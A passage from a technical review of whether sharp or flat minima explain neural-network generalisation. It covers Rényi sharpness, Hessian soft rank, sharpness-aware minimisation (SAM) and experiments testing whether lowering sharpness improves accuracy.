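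The theory supports Rényi sharpness less strongly than the correlations do. Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds on test loss. The derivation of one leads first to ln det H, the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues of H. They then treat the trace as a constant, since rescaling can give it any value, and replace what remains with a larger quantity, the Rényi sharpness. At minimum B, this step replaces about −461 with −4.6. In their experiments, ln det H for the whole network correlated negatively with the gap on all six tasks, from −0.20 to −0.61.

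Zhang and colleagues tested their measure on networks they had not trained, using the same 56 ImageNet transformers and 72 CLIP networks as Andriushchenko and colleagues. They reported a strong and consistent correlation with the generalisation gap on ImageNet for both groups. This is the best evidence for the measure, because its designers had no control over how those networks were trained. However, they used only the last layer for CLIP, and the comparison does not cover the unusual images on which sharper CLIP networks had done better.

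All these correlations come from collections of networks in which several settings vary together, so they don't establish whether Rényi sharpness still correlates with generalisation when only one setting changes. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate with the batch size, following the rule used by Goyal and colleagues. This keeps the noise ratio roughly constant, so the results provide little evidence about the large-batch gap at a fixed learning rate.

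### Counting the directions that the data determine

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose the soft rank of the Hessian. If c is the strength of weight decay, the soft rank is

Tr[H(H + cI)⁻¹] = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c).

Each eigenvalue, however large, adds at most 1 to the sum. It adds almost 1 if it is much larger than c, and almost nothing if it is much smaller. The soft rank is therefore roughly the number of directions in which the training data, rather than the penalty on large weights, determine the solution.

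The justification comes from classical statistics. As the number of training examples n grows, the expected gap between test and training loss approaches

(1/n) · Tr(C·H_c⁻¹),

where C describes how much the gradient varies between examples and H_c is the Hessian with the weight penalty included. Shoham and colleagues show that C equals the ordinary Hessian H under two conditions. The network must be calibrated, so that, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%. Its errors and its confidence must also be unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs. The expected gap is then the soft rank divided by n. With a soft rank of 500 and 50,000 examples, it would be 0.01.

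The soft rank also limits the effect of rescaling. In the two-weight example, the largest eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With c = 0.01, the soft rank is 0.995 at the first solution and 0.9999 at the second, so a fiftyfold difference in curvature changes the soft rank by only about 0.005.

Calibration is a demanding condition, because networks that fit their training data perfectly are often overconfident. For such networks, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by Tr(C)/Tr(H), which compares the network's errors with its uncertainty. They acknowledge that training data can't provide a useful estimate of this factor when a network overfits. The factor approaches zero on the training set, but can grow without limit on new data if the network makes confident mistakes. They report that the soft rank gives robust estimates of the generalisation gap compared with other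 measures, but the theory supports it mainly for networks that are not too overconfident.

Soft rank and Rényi sharpness can rank the same minima in opposite orders, so they can't both be right in general. For example, suppose the soft rank with c = 1 is about 50 at one minimum, A, and 91 at another, B. B is then sharper by soft rank, and remains so for every positive c. But A is sharper by Rényi sharpness, because its largest eigenvalue accounts for about half of its total curvature, while each of B's eigenvalues accounts for 1%. Comparing the two measures directly on the same networks, with α and c fixed in advance, would be more informative than comparing each separately with older measures.

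### Language models trained from scratch

There is less evidence about language models trained from scratch than about image classifiers. The BERT results come from fine-tuning a single set of pretrained weights. Kalra and colleagues measured curvature in large language models to track training, not to predict which models generalise better.

Pretraining leaves little generalisation gap for sharpness to predict, so researchers can instead ask whether flatter models do better on later tasks. Shoham and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Hong Liu and others found a strong correlation between the trace of the Hessian in pretraining and the gap on later tasks, and proved a result for a special case with synthetic tasks. This is encouraging for the ordinary trace, but success on a later task also depends on how similar that task is to the pretraining data.

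## Experiments that change sharpness on purpose

A correlation between sharpness and test accuracy may be due to whatever changed the sharpness, not to sharpness itself. A stronger test is to lower sharpness deliberately and check whether test accuracy improves. If it repeatedly doesn't, low sharpness is unlikely to be what makes networks generalise. If accuracy does improve, the improvement may still have another cause, because a training method that lowers sharpness also changes other things, such as the size of the weights.

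Rescaling a finished network changes its sharpness but not its predictions. If sharpness affects generalisation, it must do so during training, by influencing which function the network learns.

### How SAM works

Keskar and colleagues had wanted to minimise the highest loss in a neighbourhood of the weights, but found this too expensive. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM as a cheap approximation. It looks for weights w that minimise

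(largest value of f(w + ε) over all changes ε of length at most ρ) + λ‖w‖².

The second term is an ordinary penalty on large weights. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖, which is at distance ρ from w.
3. Compute the gradient on the same batch at this new point.
4. Go back to w and update it with the gradient from step 3.

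Step 2 approximates the loss as linear, so the worst change of length ρ points along the gradient. SAM takes this single step instead of searching for the worst nearby weights. It needs two gradients per update instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

The two-weight network from earlier shows how this favours flat solutions. Its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and at (2, 0.6) the ordinary gradient is (0.12, 0.40). With ρ = 0.1, SAM moves to about (2.03, 0.70) and finds a gradient of (0.29, 0.83), in which the larger weight has a slightly bigger share. Small ordinary steps keep w₁² − w₂² constant and end at about (1.97, 0.51), where the largest eigenvalue is 4.2. SAM's steps shrink that difference, so the weights move some way towards (1, 1), the flattest solution. (Here the extra flatness makes no difference to test error, since both solutions compute the same function.)

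The exact gradient of the SAM objective has a further term, because the uphill point depends on w. Foret and colleagues left this term out to save time. Including it made the results worse in an initial experiment, which was an early sign that SAM's success might not come from minimising its stated objective.

### The gains, as first reported

The table gives some of the test errors that Foret and colleagues reported.

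| Network | Data | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, 100 epochs | ImageNet | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-152, 200 epochs | ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| EfficientNet-L2, fine-tuned | ImageNet | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10, 60% of training labels randomised | 51.8% | 9.5% |

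For ordinary training, the first three rows give the better of two results, one with the same number of epochs as SAM and one with twice as many, so SAM's extra computation does not explain its gains there. The two ResNet rows on ImageNet compare equal numbers of epochs, which gives SAM about twice the computation. With 200 epochs, ordinary training of ResNet-50 reached an error of 22.3%, slightly better than SAM with 100. For ResNet-152, SAM reached 19.2% in 100 epochs, while ordinary training never got below 20.3%.

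SAM also made the networks flatter. In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, the largest eigenvalue was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM.

SAM is still in use and under development. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, list it with weight decay and data augmentation among commonly used regularisation techniques, and *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes a new implementation. Research interest is only a rough guide to how many practitioners use SAM. The doubled computation matters most for the largest models.

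### Why the uphill step needs a small batch

SAM's objective refers to the loss on the whole training set, but in practice each uphill step uses only a few examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that the gains depend on this. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with batches of 128, and compared ordinary training with three ways of changing the weights before computing the gradient:

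- a random change
- an uphill step computed on the whole training set
- an uphill step computed on 128 examples.

Only the last improved test error substantially. The second is the closest to the stated objective, yet it helped little.

The PAC-Bayes bound that Foret and colleagues used to justify SAM can't explain why the one successful method is the one that takes the worst-case weight change separately for each small batch. The proof concerns random changes to the weights, and then replaces the average loss under those changes with the worst case, which makes the bound looser. Taking the worst case separately for each small batch makes it looser again. Going by the bound, random changes should therefore work best and the successful method worst.

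Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two simpler explanations for the benefit of small batches and found evidence against both. The first is that a single uphill step gets closer to the true maximum when it uses fewer examples, so small batches might just make the search for that maximum more accurate. However, taking ten steps instead of one did not noticeably lower the test error. The second is that small batches make batch normalisation noisier, which can help generalisation. But the benefit remained with group normalisation, which does not depend on the batch.

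Another possibility is that small batches make SAM reduce a different kind of sharpness. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that, for a very small radius, SAM penalises the largest eigenvalue when it uses the whole training set and the trace when it uses one example at a time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results therefore count against the largest eigenvalue more than against sharpness in general. However, random changes to the weights hardly helped, even though they should also penalise the trace.

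In another comparison, limited to networks with no training errors, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured worst-case sharpness separately on batches of 128 examples and averaged the results. A network trained by SAM with batches of 1,024 was flatter than one trained by ordinary SGD with batches of 128, but its test error was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. When both methods used the same batch size, the SAM network was both flatter and more accurate. The flatter network therefore had the lower test error at a given batch size but not across batch sizes, which is the comparison that matters for the large-batch gap.

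They also switched SAM on or off partway through training. On CIFAR-100, networks that used SAM for up to the first 70% of the epochs and then ordinary training did no better than networks that never used it. Switching SAM on for only about the last 10% clearly reduced test error, and on CIFAR-10 the weights stayed in the same basin as before. SAM's benefit therefore doesn't come from steering training into a better basin early on. In Keskar's warm-start experiment, by contrast, the benefit of small batches seemed to persist after a switch to large ones.

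### Lowering the largest eigenvalue in several ways

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) changed the Hessian's largest eigenvalue in several ways and checked whether test accuracy changed with it. In most experiments, they trained VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached 99%. They compared batches of 100 and 5,000 images. They tested dropout with a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST.

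| Change to training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Batch size and learning rate raised in proportion | falls | stays about the same |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 5,000 | falls | falls slightly |
| Dropout raised to 0.2 | falls | rises slightly |
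| Dropout raised much further | falls | falls |
| Batch normalisation added, high learning rate | stays about the same | rises |

The two columns move in opposite directions only for small batches and moderate dropout. If the largest eigenvalue controlled generalisation, they would do so in every row.

The third row compares, for example, batches of 100 at a learning rate of 0.005 with batches of 500 at 0.025. Both settings have the same noise ratio and reach the same accuracy, but the larger batch gives a flatter network because its learning rate is higher. Jastrzębski and colleagues had found that both sharpness and accuracy followed the noise ratio, but in these runs only accuracy did.

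Some large-batch runs had about the same largest eigenvalue as small-batch runs, but the small-batch networks were much more accurate. Removing the difference in sharpness did not remove the accuracy gap. At least for this measure of sharpness, this is direct evidence against claim 3, that sharpness causes the accuracy lost with large batches.

The result does not hold for every network. With batch normalisation, both SAM and higher learning rates improved accuracy even with batches of 5,000, although the SAM result comes from a single run per setting. Keskar's networks all used batch normalisation, so SAM might have helped them. Kaur and colleagues also stopped training at the same training accuracy, not the same loss, so differences in the networks' confidence could have affected the eigenvalues. They note that their findings may not apply to other measures of sharpness, such as the trace.

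### Flatter solutions with larger weights

The learning rate affects the norm of the weights as well as sharpness. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025; ICML 2026), Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent to the same loss at many learning rates. Below a critical rate, sharpness and the norm of the final weights changed little. Above it, sharpness fell, as the 2/η limit requires, while the norm rose. This happened with fully connected and convolutional networks and with a vision transformer.

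Raising the learning rate does not isolate the effect of sharpness, because a change in test error could come from sharpness, from the norm of the solution, or from something else that changes with them. Test error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate in some settings and kept falling as the rate rose in others. Low learning rates gave the solutions with the smallest norm, which never generalised best.

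Matveev and colleagues used a small model with output w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ to show how the two effects can conflict. The true rule is x₁ + x₂, and the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 3. Any weights with w₁² + 2w₂² = 3 fit this example perfectly. The table compares three such solutions. The test error is the mean squared error when x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Solution | w₁², w₂² | Squared norm | Largest eigenvalue | Test error |
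|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | 0, 1.5 | 1.5 | 24 | 1.25 |
| True rule | 1, 1 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Flattest | 3, 0 | 3 | 12 | 5 |

The flattest solution relies entirely on the smaller input and generalises worst. A learning rate of 0.1 excludes solutions with an eigenvalue above 20, which pushes training away from the smallest-norm solution and towards the true rule. A higher rate excludes the true rule as well. Reducing sharpness therefore improves generalisation up to a point and then worsens it, even though the loss on the training example is zero throughout.

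This is one artificial example. In a simple classification model that Matveev and colleagues also studied, the flattest solution generalised better than the one with the smallest norm, so whether it is better to favour flatness or a small norm depends on the task.

### When the flattest solution only memorises

Wen and colleagues tested SAM on a problem where they could calculate the lowest possible sharpness. Each input has 30 coordinates, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained four two-layer ReLU networks, which differed only in small details of design, on 100 examples, applying SAM to one example at a time. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. A bias is a constant added to a unit's input, and layer normalisation rescales the signals within a layer separately for each example.

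| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | yes | yes |
| Bias | no | no |
| Bias and simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| Bias and simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

The answers in the middle column come from proofs, and those in the last column come from experiments. The batch normalisation proof needs a strong condition on the training set.

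A network with a bias can memorise the training set. Each training example has its own hidden unit, with the bias set so that the unit is active only on that example. The output is then right on all 100 training examples and zero on every other input. Wen and colleagues count a zero output as an error, and there are about a billion possible inputs, so the test error is almost 100%.

This network is nevertheless as flat as any solution can be. When a network fits the data exactly under squared error, the trace is

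(2/n) · Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where f is now the network's output and ∇f(xᵢ) is its gradient with respect to the weights on training example i. They prove that each squared length is at least 2√31, or about 11.1, so the trace is at least 22.3. The memorising network reaches this minimum. So does a network with four active units that computes the correct rule, which means that sharpness can't distinguish between perfect generalisation and none.

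Without a bias, a unit that is inactive on some input x is normally active on −x. It therefore responds to about half of all inputs and can't respond to just one example. In this case, the flattest solutions provably generalise once the number of examples is somewhat larger than the number of coordinates.

Wen and colleagues compared SAM with gradient descent plus weight decay on the network with a bias. SAM reached a much flatter solution that generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs.

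With layer normalisation (the last row of the table), the memorising solution is again among the flattest, but SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Both kinds of solution have low sharpness, so that alone can't explain why SAM found the one that generalises. Something else about how SAM trains must favour it. These networks are tiny, but they provide the clearest case in which SAM improves generalisation for reasons beyond sharpness.

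### Regularised networks that are sharper and better

The opposite test is to improve generalisation by other means and see whether sharpness falls. In 2017, *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* reported this test on DenseNet, an image network, with CIFAR-100. Without regularisation, larger batches gave a larger top eigenvalue, as Keskar and colleagues had found. But networks trained with regularisation generalised better than those trained without it, even though they tended to have larger eigenvalues.

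Mason-Williams and colleagues made a broader comparison. They trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with ten random seeds for each setting. For a given seed, every network started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. The networks differed only in whether weight decay, data augmentation or SAM was added, alone or in some combinations. They used three measures, including relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines each weight with the slope of the loss along it.

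The regularised networks, including some trained with SAM, were often sharper than the unregularised ones. They also tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, better-calibrated probabilities and higher accuracy on corrupted images. Flatter networks had smaller gaps among the unregularised networks, but not among those trained with both augmentation and SAM. As with mixup earlier, a relation within one training recipe did not hold between recipes.

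Differences in confidence may partly explain why the regularised networks were sharper. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the networks for a fixed number of epochs rather than to a fixed training loss. Regularisation usually stops a network from becoming extremely confident on its training data, and under cross-entropy a less confident network has higher curvature. The unregularised networks may therefore have looked flat partly because their training loss was so close to zero. This would weaken the evidence for the explanation Mason-Williams and colleagues prefer, that regularisation makes the learned function itself more complex.

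A smaller experiment avoids part of this problem by changing the task. Networks learned to separate two rings of points, which were moved closer together while all other training settings stayed fixed. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the space between the rings shrank. When the space is narrow, a small movement of the decision boundary is enough to cause mistakes. With randomised labels instead, the boundary had to twist around individual points, and the networks were orders of magnitude sharper as measured by relative flatness. A network can therefore be sharp because it has memorised noise or because the classes in its task are close together.

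### Why training finds flat minima

Flatness may affect which minima training finds more than how well they generalise. According to the volume hypothesis, training usually ends in flat minima because they occupy much more of the weight space. The difference in volume can be huge in high dimensions. If one basin is half as wide as another in each of 100 directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

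Fan and colleagues used this idea to explain why the networks they trained on more data were accurate despite their sharper basins. Networks trained on 10% or 100% of MNIST were also minima of the loss on a 1% sample, but training on that sample never reached them because their basins were too small. As the training set grew, the basins of the poor solutions shrank or disappeared, and those of the good solutions became large by comparison.

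In this account, a good minimum only has to be larger than its competitors on the data at hand, not flat in absolute terms. Claim 2, that sharper networks generalise worse, may therefore hold among the minima of one training set but fail when the amount of data changes. However, the experiment changes the data, so it doesn't test whether making a network flatter on the same data would improve its generalisation.

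### Alternatives to flatness

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sharpness*, propose that nonuniformity, defined by the size and structure of the gradient noise, matters more than sharpness. They report that, among minima of similar sharpness, stochastic training tends to end at those with lower nonuniformity. Their theory links the size of the noise to the expected generalisation gap. In their experiments, nonuniformity correlated with generalisation more strongly than sharpness did, especially in transformers, and training guided by nonuniformity gave better results than training guided by flatness.

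This is a plausible candidate for the missing factor, though it may not be the best predictor in every comparison. In the 2019 study, gradient noise at the end of training predicted the generalisation gap less well than the best sharpness measure did. Training guided by nonuniformity also shares SAM's weakness as a causal test, because it can change other properties of the network.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest sparsity as an explanation for SAM's benefit in a simpler class of models. They analysed diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient of a linear rule is a difference of two squared weights, on a task where most inputs are irrelevant. Starting from the same weights, SAM tends to reach solutions with fewer large coefficients than ordinary training does. The effect is much stronger when SAM takes the uphill step separately for each example, which is consistent with their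 image experiments, where small batches were important. But sparse solutions in models of this kind can also be flat on average, so sparsity and flatness are not fully separate explanations.

Recent theory gives SAM some guarantees without explaining its advantage. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, studied wide networks with one hidden layer on two-class problems. Using full-batch SAM for T steps on n examples, they bound the expected gap between test and training loss by a quantity of order

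g²/n + 1/T,

where g is how far the weights must move from their starting values to reach a loss of at most 1/T. Unlike many PAC-Bayes bounds for SAM, theirs does not grow with the number of weights.

But the theorem requires a radius ρ of at most 1/(ηT²). With a learning rate η of 0.1 and T = 1,000 steps, that limit is 0.00001, whereas Foret and colleagues recommend 0.05 as a default. The theorem also allows ρ = 0, which is ordinary gradient descent. It therefore shows that SAM can generalise well in this setting, but gives no reason to expect it to do better than ordinary training.

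### Direct evidence on claims 2 and 3

The evidence supports claim 2 only as a tendency within a fixed training recipe. At a given batch size, SAM often makes a network both flatter and more accurate. When the recipe changes, a flatter network can easily be less accurate, and Wen and colleagues showed that even the flattest solutions do not always generalise well.

Claim 3, that sharpness is the main cause of the large-batch gap, has less support. If it were true, making a large-batch network as flat as a small-batch one should recover most of the lost accuracy. Kaur and colleagues matched the largest Hessian eigenvalue and still found a large gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's large-batch SAM network was flatter, by a different measure, than the small-batch network they compared it with, but it was less accurate.

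Sharpness could still contribute to the gap in some networks, since SAM helped large-batch training when Kaur and colleagues used batch normalisation. To measure that contribution, researchers would have to tune the learning rate separately for each batch size, stop every run at the same training loss, and lower sharpness by several unrelated methods. If sharpness is a cause, equal reductions in it should recover similar amounts of accuracy whichever method is used.
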